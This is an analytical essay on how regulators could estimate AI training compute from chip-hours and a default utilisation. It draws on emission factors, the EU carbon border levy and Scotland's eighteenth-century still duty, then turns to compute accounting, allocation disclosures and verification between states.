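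A default utilisation that is unbiased for total compute can still be biased for the average developer. If one developer runs at 20% utilisation and another at 60%, with equal chip-hours, a default of 40% gives exactly the right total. However, the first developer's estimate is 2 times its true compute and the second's is 0.67 times, so the ratios average 1.33. The overestimates are proportionally larger than the underestimates because the true utilisation, u, is the denominator in u0 ÷ u.

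Random error is therefore a minor problem for a statistical office estimating how much compute a country's developers used in a year, but bias is a serious one. Accuracy across all developers doesn't help a developer close to a legal threshold, because the law applies to its model alone, and an underestimate for another developer doesn't offset an overestimate for its own model.

The error for a single developer may not average out over time either. If the developer's low utilisation comes from a slow network, the default will overstate the compute used in every run on that cluster, even if errors look random across the industry.

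## What default values have done in other regulated industries

No regulator appears to have applied a default utilisation to AI developers yet, so there is no record of how well one works. Environmental and tax authorities have much more experience applying a single default to producers whose efficiency varies. In some cases researchers later measured the same producers, and in one case the producers redesigned their equipment to profit from the default.

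### Emission factors and the three tiers

Governments calculate most greenhouse gas emissions instead of measuring them:

emissions = activity × emission factor

The activity might be the amount of gas power stations burn, and the emission factor is the average emissions per unit of gas. The hardware-based estimate of training compute has the same form, with chip-hours as the activity and peak speed times utilisation as the factor.

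The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, sets out three tiers of method in its 2006 guidelines for national greenhouse gas inventories. In Tier 1, a country multiplies its activity by an international default emission factor. In Tier 2, it uses a factor specific to its own fuels and technology. In Tier 3, it uses detailed models or data from individual sites. Under the guidelines, countries should use Tier 2 or 3 for the sources that matter most to their total and may use Tier 1 for the rest.

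Defaults can be accurate for one gas and inaccurate for another, even at the same site. If power stations burn 1,000 terajoules of natural gas, the Tier 1 factors give 56,100 tonnes of carbon dioxide, with a range of 54,300 to 58,300, and one tonne of methane, with a range of 0.3 to 3. Carbon dioxide emissions depend almost entirely on the carbon in the fuel, whereas methane emissions depend on how completely each plant burns the fuel. Utilisation resembles methane emissions because it depends on how the operator runs the equipment.

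### Methane from oil and gas

Leaks from oil and gas sites vary even more. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) built much of its emissions inventory by counting pieces of equipment and multiplying each count by an average leak. In a 2018 paper in *Science*, Alvarez and colleagues tested the inventory by scaling up measurements from individual facilities to the whole country. They checked the result against aircraft measurements over areas with about 30% of US gas production. They estimated emissions of 13 million tonnes of methane in 2015, or 2.3% of the gas produced. The EPA's figure was lower, and theirs exceeded it by about 60%, probably because the inventory missed emissions from equipment that was not working normally.

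Later surveys found larger gaps. Sherwin and colleagues (*Nature*, 2024) combined about a million aerial measurements of sites in six US regions. Losses ranged from 0.75% to 9.63% of gas production, depending on the region. The average was 2.95%, roughly three times the government's estimate. In 11 of the 15 surveys, fewer than 2% of well sites caused at least half of all well-site emissions.

Such a distribution makes a default hard to set even for an honest regulator. Suppose that 990 sites leak 1 kilogram an hour and 10 sites leak 100, so the true average is about 2 kilograms. A regulator who measures 50 sites at random has about a 60% chance of missing all ten large leaks, and would then set the default at 1 kilogram, half the correct value. If the sample includes one of the ten, the default will be about 3 kilograms, which is 50% too high.

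Utilisation has a ceiling, so it cannot be hundreds of times the average, as the leak from a broken valve can. Its outliers are at the low end, in runs such as Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, which had an apparent utilisation of 5%. A few such runs in a sample would pull the default down, and the regulator would then underestimate other developers' compute.

### The EU's carbon border levy

The EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism (CBAM) combines defaults with measurement. Since 1 January 2026, importers of iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity have had to pay for the greenhouse gases emitted in making them abroad, by buying one certificate for each tonne that remains after deductions. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2083* (2025) lets importers of goods other than electricity declare either actual emissions, which an accredited verifier must check, or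 the European Commission's default values, which need no verification.

The regulation also exempts anyone who imports no more than 50 tonnes a year of the covered goods other than electricity and hydrogen. The exemption frees most importers from the paperwork but should leave at least 99% of the emissions within the levy.

The European Commission deliberately set the defaults high in its *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2621* (2025), reasoning that the levy would fail if importers could choose a default below their goods' actual emissions. If the Commission lacks reliable data on a product from a country, it uses the average of the ten exporting countries with the highest emissions per tonne. An importer who does not know where a producer bought its input materials must use the highest value for any country, so that nobody gains by claiming ignorance.

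Most defaults also carry a mark-up of 10% in 2026, 20% in 2027 and 30% from 2028, with a lower rate for fertilisers. The mark-up is meant to cover plants that emit more than their country's average. The Commission considered plant-level data from abroad too hard to verify, so it based the mark-up on how much plants inside the EU differ from the EU average. A regulator of AI might similarly have to use data from the few developers that publish their utilisation to estimate how much it varies among all developers.

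Some defaults were well above average even before the mark-up. According to *Draft CBAM default values act clarifies revision logic*, an article from the steel distributors' association EUROMETAL, the defaults originally came from a model by the Commission's Joint Research Centre. The Commission replaced a default with the 90th percentile of the data in importers' reports if there were more than 30 data points for that product and country, the country supplied more than 3% of imports, and the change raised the default. European steelmakers had complained that the original values were too low, and importers that they were too high.

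The choice of category has a large effect on the bill. SMM (2026), a metals-market data company, calculated the levy on one common type of cold-rolled stainless steel, using the 2026 defaults and the second-quarter certificate price. The levy would be about €626 on a tonne from Indonesia and about €178 on a tonne from the United States. The product and the certificate price are the same, so the difference comes from the country defaults.

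The Indonesian default, before the mark-up, is about 8.69 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel. At the third-quarter certificate price of €82.32 (SteelOrbis, *EU CBAM certificate price rises to €82.32 for Q3 2026*, 2026), the 10% mark-up adds about €72 per tonne of steel, and a 30% mark-up would add about €215. An importer of 10,000 tonnes could save about €715,000 this year by proving that the producer's emissions equal the default before the mark-up, assuming the same deduction for free allowances. An importer of 60 tonnes would save only about €4,300, which may not cover the cost of verification.

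Producers must do considerable work to supply actual data. EUROMETAL's *EC publishes sector-specific CBAM guidance for iron and steel* reports that producers must keep a monitoring plan in English and store supporting documents for at least six years. If a steelmaker buys semi-finished material without a verified figure, the default value applies to that material.

Defaults also create administrative work, because someone has to compile and maintain the tables. In July 2026 the European Commission had to correct its tables retroactively. The Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1740* (2026) attributes the errors to transcription mistakes made in the rush to meet the January deadline. Values for some countries were missing, so their exporters had to use a general fallback value that was often higher.

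The United Kingdom has chosen broader categories for the levy it will introduce in January 2027. SteelOrbis' *UK publishes illustrative CBAM rate and default emissions values* (2026) reports that each steel product will have a single default for all countries of origin in 2027 and 2028, set at the trade-weighted average plus 10%. Country-specific values will follow in 2029. The Climate Leadership Council's *UK CBAM Default Values Comments* (2026), a submission from a US advocacy group, had objected that a global default overcharges efficient producers and lets dirty ones pay too little. The first concern is weaker than the second, because efficient producers can submit actual data and dirty ones have no reason to.

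CBAM shows how a legislator can design such a system, but it is too early to tell how well it works. Importers' first declarations are not due until 30 September 2027, so nobody yet knows how many will choose verified data over default values. Accurate verified data can also mislead, because a producer can send its cleanest goods to the EU and sell the rest elsewhere. The Brussels Times' *EU agrees to tighten carbon rules with new taxes on imports* reports that a provisional deal of 1 December 2026 includes measures against this "resource shuffling" and would extend the levy to 417 more types of goods from 2028.

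### Scotland's duty on stills

Scotland's eighteenth-century whisky duty shows what can happen when producers cannot escape a default by submitting data but can change how they work. Tax officials could not measure each still's daily output, so the government taxed its capacity instead. According to Whisky Magazine, an act of 1786 charged Lowland distillers 30 shillings a year per gallon of capacity. Kennetpans' *1786 Wash Act*, a page on a website about a historic distillery, puts the fee at £2 10s. The government set the fee on the assumption that a distiller would run about seven batches a week.

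The duty of 30 shillings, or 360 old pence, came to about one penny per batch for each gallon of capacity. A distiller who ran twice as many batches would halve the duty per batch.

In 1788 a visitor to Leith suggested building a shallow still for this purpose, and the Steins, Scotland's largest distilling family, adopted the idea about a year later. Their stills were broad and saucer-shaped, with a larger furnace underneath, so the liquid boiled much sooner. The Treasury soon alleged that Scottish distillers were running more than forty batches a week, almost six times the presumed number. Kennetpans' *SHALLOW STILL c1786* claims up to 94 batches in 24 hours, and Whisky Magazine claims 480 at one distillery, or one every three minutes. The true speed is uncertain, because these are popular histories and the Treasury had a stake in the matter, but all of them describe a default that fell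 far behind actual output.

The government raised the fee repeatedly, and the distillers kept working faster. Fewer than a dozen Lowland distillers could afford the new equipment, so the higher fees were hardest on those who worked at the old speed. The whisky also got worse, and Lowland spirit gained a poor reputation.

A default utilisation works like such a charge on equipment, because it counts chip-hours and assumes a fixed output for each. Under a default of 40%, a developer could use 7.0 million H100-hours and be counted as below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, even if its actual utilisation was 52% and it had used 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

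The response would probably be milder than in Scotland, for two reasons. First, the gain is limited, because utilisation cannot exceed 100%, whereas a distiller could go from seven batches a week to hundreds. Second, a default utilisation would mostly reward developers for the high utilisation they already want, whereas the duty on stills led distillers to work in a way that made their product worse. At 40% utilisation, the same run would take 9.1 million hours, so at $2 an hour the improvement saves $4.2 million even without any rule. The default could still influence a choice between otherwise similar options, such as whether to train in 16-bit or 8-bit, if the regulator's table of peak speeds does not distinguish between them.

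### What a poor proxy costs

Economists have worked out how much society loses when a tax relies on an imperfect measure. Suppose steelmakers A, B and C emit 1, 5 and 6 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel, and each sells about a million tonnes of steel a year. Each tonne of CO2 does €80 of harm. An ideal tax would be €80 per tonne of steel for A, €400 for B and €480 for C. A government that knows only the average of 4 tonnes would charge all three €320 per tonne of steel. For each tonne, A would pay €240 too much, B €80 too little and C €160 too little.

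Assume also that each extra euro of tax reduces a producer's sales by 1,000 tonnes. A then sells 240,000 tonnes less than it would under the ideal tax. The benefit lost ranges from almost nothing to €240 per tonne, so it averages €120, and the total loss is €28.8 million. B sells 80,000 tonnes too many at an average loss of €40, or €3.2 million. C sells 160,000 tonnes too many at an average loss of €80, or €12.8 million. The losses total €44.8 million a year.

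Each loss is half the error multiplied by the change in sales, and the change in sales is itself proportional to the error:

loss = ½ × s × (tax charged − ideal tax)²

Here s is the number of tonnes by which sales fall for each euro of tax. The loss grows with the square of the error, so an error twice as large causes four times the loss. If s is the same for every producer, the total loss is proportional to the sum of squared errors, which an ordinary regression minimises.

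*The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies* (Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues, 2020) uses this connection to estimate the cost of an imperfect policy from standard statistics. A regression of the true harm on whatever the government can tax gives an R², the share of the variation in harm that the taxed quantity explains. Under certain conditions, R² is also the share of the possible gain that the policy achieves, where 0% is the best single tax for everyone and 100% is a perfect tax for each producer.

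In the example, suppose the government can distinguish two production methods. If A uses one and B and C use the other, the defaults become 1 and 5.5 tonnes. A pays the right amount, and B's and C's payments are each off by €40. The loss falls from €44.8 million to €1.6 million, which is 96% of the possible gain, and R² is also 96%. Two categories help much less if they group clean producers with dirty ones. If A and C share a method, their common default is 3.5 tonnes and their payments are each off by €200. The loss is still €40 million, and R² is 11%.

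The correspondence is exact only if errors are unrelated to how strongly producers respond to the tax and customers do not systematically switch between overtaxed and undertaxed producers. Jacobsen and colleagues present the method as a way to judge a policy with very little market data, so a regulator could use it before collecting more.

The R² of 0.897 that Erben and colleagues found cannot be used in this way, because it is based on total compute across models of different sizes. A default should instead be judged by comparing each developer's true FLOP per chip-hour with the value the regulator assumes. If all developers have the same default, R² for this comparison is zero by definition, however carefully the regulator chose the default.

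### How clean producers reveal themselves

*Adverse Selection as a Policy Instrument* (Cicala, Hémous and Olsen, 2022) proposes letting firms choose between a tax on the emissions they verifiably disclose and a tax based on the average emissions of firms that disclose nothing. The government has to know total emissions, but not how much each firm emitted. The proposal is meant for cases in which monitoring every firm would cost too much, or the firms are outside the government's jurisdiction.

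With the same three steelmakers, the government starts from a total of 12 million tonnes of CO2 for 3 million tonnes of steel. The default is therefore 4 tonnes, or €320 per tonne of steel, and the choices unfold as follows:

1. A discloses its emissions of 1 tonne and pays €80 instead of €320.
2. The government subtracts A's million tonnes from the total. The remaining 11 million tonnes belong to B and C, so their default rises to 5.5 tonnes, or €440.
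3. B was content with €320, but now pays €40 more than its own emissions justify. It discloses and pays €400.
4. Only C's 6 million tonnes remain, and C pays €480.

All three now pay the ideal tax, even though nobody has measured C. Economists call this process unravelling. C can now lower its tax only by cutting its emissions and proving it, whereas under the original default a cut would have saved it nothing. The example ignores changes in sales, which would slightly alter the averages.

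Cicala and colleagues applied the policy to methane from oil and gas fields and found significant gains over a tax on output alone. Henriet (2023), commenting on their paper, notes that they also studied imported steel and stresses how much firms within one industry differ. These findings are calculations of what the policy would do, not results from a government that tried it.

Verification can also cost society more than it is worth. When B discloses, it saves €40 on each of a million tonnes, or €40 million. But C pays about €40 million more, so society gains only €1.6 million, which is what remained of the original loss. If verification costs B €5 million, B will still pay for it, and society will be €3.4 million worse off. Producers' eagerness to submit their own data therefore doesn't prove to a regulator that the extra accuracy justifies its cost.

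CBAM differs from this design because its defaults do not rise automatically when clean producers leave the pool. The Commission must revise them by December 2027. Until then, the mark-up is a rough substitute for the rise that unravelling would produce.

### What changes when the product is an AI model

For training compute, developers with low hardware utilisation would disclose their figures because their true compute is below the default estimate, while those with high utilisation would not. The equivalent of a "clean" producer in this market is therefore a developer that gets less work out of its hardware.

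A legal threshold also weakens the incentive to disclose. Suppose three developers each use 8 million H100-hours, at utilisations of 20%, 40% and 60%. A default of 40% puts each of them at 1.14 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU's threshold. The developer at 20% used only 5.7 × 10^24, so it discloses and escapes the presumption of systemic risk. The regulator then raises the default to 50%, the average of the other two. Under a tax, the developer at 40% would now disclose as well. Under a threshold, it gains nothing by disclosing because its true compute of 1.14 × 10^25 is also above the line, so the unravelling stops after one step.

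If each of the three had used only 3 million hours, every estimate would be 4.3 × 10^24, and none of them would have had a reason to disclose. A regulator that relied on voluntary data would therefore learn about utilisation only from developers near the threshold that have a reason to disclose it, which is a poor sample for setting the next default.

The method of Jacobsen and colleagues does not apply directly either. In their method, losses grow with the square of the error for every producer. An error near a threshold causes no loss unless it changes the outcome, in which case it causes the full loss from a wrong decision. The R² of a default could be useful for a fee per FLOP, but no current rule charges one.

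Because there are few AI developers, data for setting a default is scarce and each developer can influence the result. The Commission wanted more than 30 data points before it replaced a modelled CBAM default for one product from one country, whereas Epoch AI had utilisation estimates for only 22 models. If five developers each report 40% utilisation and the regulator averages their figures, the default is 40%. If one of them reports 20% instead, the default falls to 36% and everyone's estimated compute falls by a tenth.

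Confidentiality is also harder to protect. In the steel example, anyone who knows the total and the figures for A and B can work out C's emissions. A regulator that published the average utilisation of two developers would disclose each one's figure to the other. But it is feasible to measure a few dozen AI developers individually, and not every steel mill that exports to Europe, so there is less administrative reason to use a default in AI.

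Hardware also changes faster than most things regulators have applied defaults to. The carbon in a tonne of natural gas stays the same, and a steel mill can run for decades. If utilisation grows at the rate Epoch AI estimated, a default that is right today will understate compute by 17% after two years, roughly the interval the Commission allowed itself for revising the CBAM values. That error would fall within the EU's 30% margin if there were no others. A new chip or number format could make the default obsolete sooner. Scottish distillers took only about three years to exceed the output their default assumed, by changing their copper stills and using bigger fires.

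## Checking declared training against all the compute available

The methods so far all start from a training run that the developer has declared. A developer or a state could also leave a run out of its declarations, and no amount of accuracy about the declared runs would reveal it. To find it, a verifier has to look at every chip that a company or country controls and ask whether the declared uses leave room for another run. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting. The term used to mean only an estimate of what a customer had consumed, but they use it for a comparison between the sources of compute and its uses. It has four steps:

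1. List the chips and the hours for which each was available.
2. Calculate or measure how much work they did in total.
3. Subtract the declared uses that the verifier has confirmed.
4. Check whether the remainder is large enough for a run that breaks the rules.

Scher and Thiergart describe a version of this check that counts chip-hours. A data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did, and the verifier checks the entries. The operator then has to show that the remaining unverified chip-hours are too few for a violation.

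### Listing the chips

Even the list is hard to complete. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but had identified the facilities housing only 15%. Epoch AI searched only for large sites and used public sources, so a government with legal powers should do better. Satellite images reliably show data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A site at that limit, running 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, could reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 29 days.

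A list based on territory would also miss rented chips. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that in November 2026 remote access to chips, many of them in Southeast Asia, supplied about a fifth of China's compute and a third of its compute suitable for training the most advanced models. If only the tenant's country lists these chips, inspectors may have no access to them, and if the host country lists them too, they are counted twice. An agreement therefore has to assign each chip to one list.

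New US rules may produce some of the necessary records. Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence to send chips to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. ChinaTalk doubts that the US government will enforce this requirement.

### 100,000 chips for 90 days

Suppose the list is complete and contains 100,000 H100s, all available for 90 days. That is 216 million chip-hours, in which the chips could perform 7.69 × 10^26 FLOP at their 16-bit peak. The company has declared work of 3.00 × 10^26 FLOP and the verifier has confirmed all of it. Without measurements, the verifier has to assume an average utilisation to calculate the total:

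| | 40% assumed | 50% assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Total work (FLOP) | 3.08 × 10^26 | 3.85 × 10^26 |
| Confirmed declared work (FLOP) | 3.00 × 10^26 | 3.00 × 10^26 |
| Remainder (FLOP) | 7.6 × 10^24 | 8.5 × 10^25 |
| Hidden runs of 10^25 FLOP that would fit | 0 | 8 |

Changing the assumed average utilisation from 40% to 50% adds 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP to the estimate, almost eight times the EU's threshold. The verifier would have to know average utilisation to within 1.3 percentage points to notice an undeclared run of 10^25 FLOP.

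The same change affects the estimate for a single run much less, adding only 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP for the 4,000 H100s that ran for 75 days. In compute accounting, the error grows with the company's total capacity, but the threshold is fixed. The European Commission's 30% margin may be reasonable for one model, but 30% of the total in the first column is 9.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

A company's average utilisation across all its chips is also harder to guess than the utilisation of one training run. Baker and colleagues say a chip's utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. The average also changes whenever the company moves chips between training and generating text.

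The verifier can avoid guessing by assuming that a hidden run used the chips at full speed. At that speed, 10^25 FLOP in 16-bit would take 2.8 million H100-hours, or 1.3% of the company's 216 million. To rule out such a run, the company would have to account for 98.7% of its chip-hours, or more than 99.3% if it could have trained in 8-bit.

Another option is to make some chips unsuitable for large training runs. Scher and Thiergart suggest putting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections within each group and only a slow one to the outside. The slow connection could carry text to and from users but not the large updates that chips exchange in training. On its own, a group of 128 H100s would need two and a half years at full 16-bit speed to perform 10^25 FLOP, so a verifier could leave such groups out of the remainder.

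### Confirming the declared uses

A developer near a legal threshold gains by understating its training compute, but in compute accounting, a company with a hidden training run gains by overstating its declared work, because that makes the unexplained compute look smaller. An estimate that errs on the high side is therefore cautious when applied to a threshold, but in compute accounting it makes hidden training easier to miss.

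Baker and colleagues describe several ways a company could inflate the work it declares. It could claim to have run the same job more often than it did, submit code with useless calculations that its chips never carried out, or declare that a large model had generated text when a method that used less compute had predicted the output. A verifier could search for duplicate jobs, inspect the code, and ask for intermediate results that only the full calculation would produce. Baker and colleagues consider useless code the hardest of the three deceptions to detect.

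The verifier could also repeat part of the declared work. At 40% utilisation, a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP takes 7.0 million of the 216 million chip-hours, or 3.25%. If false entries in the registry cover those hours, and the verifier draws entries at random in proportion to their hours, 91 draws give a 95% chance of picking at least one false entry. This calculation assumes that repeating a job always exposes a false entry. The company also has to hand over its code and data, so Scher and Thiergart would repeat the work in a data centre that both sides trust, which they call a tall order.

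### Three ways to use external sensors

Baker and colleagues describe three accounting methods that use sensors outside the chips, such as power meters. All three need some kind of standard.

The simplest is to count active chip-hours, for instance with tamper-evident electricity meters on the units that supply the servers. The verifier then converts the confirmed operations into hours:

hours accounted for = declared model FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per hour × assumed MFU)

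The verifier has to assume a high MFU, because a company that trained more efficiently than assumed would finish its declared work early and could use the spare hours for something else. But a high assumption can also make inefficient training look suspicious. With an assumed MFU of 50%, the declared 3.00 × 10^26 FLOP account for 169 million hours, and 47 million look unexplained. If the company really trained at 40%, the work took 211 million hours, and inefficiency explains 42 million of those 47 million.

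Such a standard raises false alarms about honest companies that use their chips inefficiently. To reduce these false alarms, Baker and colleagues would set the figure at the best MFU achievable in practice and offer technical help to those who fall short of it. They acknowledge that if one state gave this help to another, it would be technology transfer, which may be unwelcome.

With the next method, the verifier estimates the number of operations from power readings. These are hardware FLOP, which include recomputation, whereas the declared figure covers model FLOP. The verifier therefore multiplies the declared figure by an allowed ratio:

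hardware FLOP accounted for = declared model FLOP × allowed ratio of hardware to model FLOP

If the company repeated every forward pass, its 3.00 × 10^26 model FLOP took 4.00 × 10^26 hardware FLOP, a hardware-to-model ratio of 4:3. A verifier who allows a ratio of only 1 will find 1.00 × 10^26 hardware FLOP unexplained. But if the verifier allows 4:3 and the company recomputes nothing, the company can hide the same amount.

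Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that the verifier set a low ratio and require companies not to exceed it. This cap is also a standard, but unlike a default utilisation it limits how developers train, so the actual ratio of a developer who complies is never higher than the allowed one. A cap of 1 would ban recomputation. That would not be a problem when running finished models, but it would make training substantially less efficient.

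A cap on recomputation does not reduce errors in the power readings. An error of 10%, about the lowest in the experiment on two V100s, would be 4 × 10^25 FLOP in this example.

The same reading can also fit different kinds of work. Baker and colleagues imagine a server that could have done either 100 FLOP of job A or 200 of job B, and another that could have done either 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator claims to have done 100 of A on the first server and 100 of B on the second. If it did 200 of B on the first and 200 of A on the second, half of its work stays hidden. To prevent this, they would accept only explanations that use the servers about as efficiently as possible.

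In their remaining method, the verifier checks whether each chip-hour shows the physical pattern expected of a confirmed job, such as the way its power draw varies over time, as Kimpson did on a single chip. This does not require counting operations. The standard is the set of reference patterns. A company might defeat the check by compressing a job into fewer hours while keeping the same pattern, and Baker and colleagues say researchers still need to find out whether this is feasible.

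### Disclosing shares of compute

Two proposals from November 2026 largely avoid the utilisation problem by focusing on shares of compute. Both come from the AI Futures Project, a group that wants AI companies to slow down the development of more capable models. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much of their compute goes to AI research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors verify the reports. He argues that nearly every rule for slowing development needs such a system, because a company could otherwise use unmonitored compute to break the rule. Auditors would have to confirm the claimed allocation for the compute they can see and establish that the company has no other compute.

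A week later, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) set out a procedure in which each company would log the chip-hours, chip type, time and user of every job, and for some jobs also the model and the data. The company would convert the hours on different chips into one unit, such as H100-equivalents. People and AI systems would then decide which jobs help make models more capable, and the company would estimate how long its chips were idle.

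The company would publish the share of its compute that goes to each use, perhaps every two weeks, along with its conversion ratios, an estimate of the error and any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. In one invented example, 64% of compute goes to research that makes models more capable, and 2% serves customers but also feeds into training. Another 19% goes to other customer use, 4% to filters against misuse and 4% to other research, while 7% is idle. Dean and Larsen would like to move most of the 66% in the first two categories to other uses, and they give a second example in which that share has fallen to 20%.

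This calculation does not depend on utilisation. If the company with 100,000 H100s spends 66% of its 216 million chip-hours on research of this kind, the share is 66% however well the chips ran. But the number of operations is 2.0 × 10^26 at 40% utilisation and 2.5 × 10^26 at 50%, a difference of five times the EU's threshold. Chip-hours are therefore enough to check a rule such as "no more than 20% of your compute", but not a limit in FLOP.

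The rule about shares also has a gap. A company that raises chip utilisation in its research from 40% to 50% gets a quarter more computation from the same hours. The effect may be larger for running models than for training them. According to *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, the same chips can deliver entirely different amounts of computation in two different configurations.

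The conversion between types of chip also needs a standard. Suppose a company does its research on 100,000 H100s and serves customers with 100,000 older chips, each of which counts as half an H100 by 16-bit speed and a quarter by 8-bit speed. Research takes 50% of the chip-hours if all chips count equally, 67% if they are converted by 16-bit speed and 80% if they are converted by 8-bit speed. Dean and Larsen's requirement to publish the conversion ratios would let outsiders see which ones a company chose, but comparing companies or enforcing a cap on the share requires every company to use the same ratios.

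Auditors would also have to check how companies classify their work. Dean and Larsen want each disclosure to describe a random sample of projects, for example 30, from the research that the company says does not make models more capable. Projects that used more compute would be proportionally more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of that compute were misclassified, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one misclassified project. Somebody would still have to recognise it from the description, and Dean and Larsen concede that the boundary is hard to define precisely.

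Larsen and Dean (2026) argue in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies were under strong pressure to cheat. This figure is an estimate for a proposed system and has not been measured. When they reposted the paper on their blog, they wrote that they were not very confident in any given detail.

The 6% could be a share of all compute or only of the research share. Six percent of all compute would be 13 million of the 216 million chip-hours, enough at 40% utilisation for 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Six percent of the research share would be 8.6 million chip-hours, or 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Either way, the error would be large enough to hide an undeclared run above the EU's threshold. But an auditor could easily distinguish a company that uses 66% of its compute to make models more capable from one that uses 20%.

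### What the verifier learns along the way

A company can usually take a regulator to court for leaking its secrets. A state that opens its data centres to a rival has no such protection, which limits how far accounting between states can go. An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about security policy, compares the problem with the 1963 negotiations over a ban on nuclear tests. The two sides could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake using instruments, so they discussed inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a technical calculation. More inspections would have given more assurance but also more opportunity for spying. The 1963 treaty did not cover underground tests.

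The article draws on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because access that shows whether a state complies can also show an adversary where it is vulnerable. This problem is worst at sites that host both permitted and prohibited work, as AI data centres do. To check that a training run stayed below a limit, a monitor might ask for data on chip inventories, utilisation and network traffic. These data could reveal how quickly the state can mobilise its compute, where its bottlenecks are and which sites are used for military work.

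Reporting only totals reduces the exposure but does not eliminate it. A series of totals may reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, especially when combined with satellite images and hiring data, and a rival can store the totals until it has better tools to analyse them. War on the Rocks concludes that better detection can make the secrecy problem worse.

The technical reply is to release only the result of the check. War on the Rocks uses the term "filterability" to mean that the inspected state should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes an environment whose only output would be a disclosure in an agreed format. The two sides would rely on repeated calculation, cross-checks and physical monitoring, so neither would have to trust the other's digital components. Baker and colleagues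 propose that inspectors read the sensors on site under the owner's supervision, as nuclear inspectors do, and that the owner be allowed to open a random sample of the devices to look for hidden functions. According to War on the Rocks, it is still conjecture whether any of this would hold up against a determined state.

A standard utilisation figure would also protect secrets, because no state would have to reveal its actual utilisation. In the example of 100,000 H100s, that secrecy would leave a verifier uncertain about 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP, the difference between 40% and 50% utilisation. To reduce that uncertainty, the verifier would have to learn more about the site, and governments would have to agree on how much uncertainty to accept, as they tried to do in 1963.

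States could also agree on a rule that is easier to check. If they limit only the number of chips each may own, Baker and colleagues note, the verifier needs a declaration of ownership and a search for hidden data centres, but does not have to check what the chips are used for. Such a limit would restrict medical research as much as weapons work. States could instead ban training and allow only the use of approved models. In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) writes that verifying a FLOP limit on training is arguably more demanding than verifying such a ban, but warns against relying entirely on the ban.

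It is also unclear how soon any of this could start. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that could be verified now or in the near future. Baker and colleagues are more cautious about the technical methods, which they expect states to be able to circumvent until research has made substantial progress. The LessWrong contributor David (in Somerville), who disclaims expertise, suggests in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that a treaty to pause training, if it came today, would probably involve shutting down the data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites to confirm that they stay off.

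## Choosing who may use the standard and keeping it current

A verifier looking for a hidden training run may need to know a company's average utilisation to within about a percentage point. It is often much easier to decide whether a declared model exceeds a threshold. If a run would stay below a threshold of 10^25 FLOP even at the highest utilisation any developer achieves, the verifier does not need to know its actual utilisation, and an inaccurate default does no harm.

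### A test with two utilisation figures

The regulator can choose a low and a high plausible utilisation and proceed as follows:

1. Add up the chip-hours of every phase that the legal definition counts, including work on rented chips.
2. Multiply the hours by the chips' peak speed, then once by the low utilisation and once by the high one.
3. If both results are on the same side of the threshold, accept the standard.
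4. If the threshold lies between them, require the developer to measure.

The table applies the test to three invented developers that train on H100s in 16-bit precision, using 20% and 60% as the two figures and the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold.

| H100-hours | FLOP at 20% | FLOP at 60% | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 1.4 × 10^24 | 4.3 × 10^24 | Below: accept |
| 8 million | 5.7 × 10^24 | 1.71 × 10^25 | Measure |
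| 30 million | 2.14 × 10^25 | 6.41 × 10^25 | Above: accept |

The first developer's model would be below the threshold whatever its utilisation was, since it would reach only 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP even at full speed. The third developer's result is less certain, because its model would also be below the threshold if the chips had run at less than 9.4% of their peak. That is unlikely but possible, since the apparent utilisation of Meta's Llama 3.2 1B was 5%. A developer that the test places above the threshold should therefore still be able to submit its own figures.

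The second developer's model exceeds the threshold if utilisation was above 35.1%, so the measurement only has to be precise enough to show which side of that figure utilisation was on. If the developer calculates 45% from its logs, with an error of up to a tenth of that figure either way, the model exceeds the threshold. If it calculates 33% with the same relative error, the true figure could be anywhere from 30% to 36%, and the regulator needs either better evidence or a rule for whether uncertain cases count as exceeding the threshold.

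The test requires measurement from every developer that uses between 4.7 and 14.0 million H100-hours. Developers budget their hours in advance, so they can tell before training starts whether they will have to keep logs. The second developer, for example, has 4,000 chips and passes 4.7 million hours on day 49 of 83. If it began recording utilisation only then, it would have no data for more than half the run.

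The two utilisation figures determine how many developers have to measure their compute. If 100 runs were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 1 and 100 million H100-hours, 24 would need measurement with figures of 20% and 60%. With 30% and 50%, only 11 would, but the regulator would then clear a run of 5 million hours at 60% utilisation, even though it used 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP. With 5% and 100%, almost no run could be misclassified, but 65 would need measurement.

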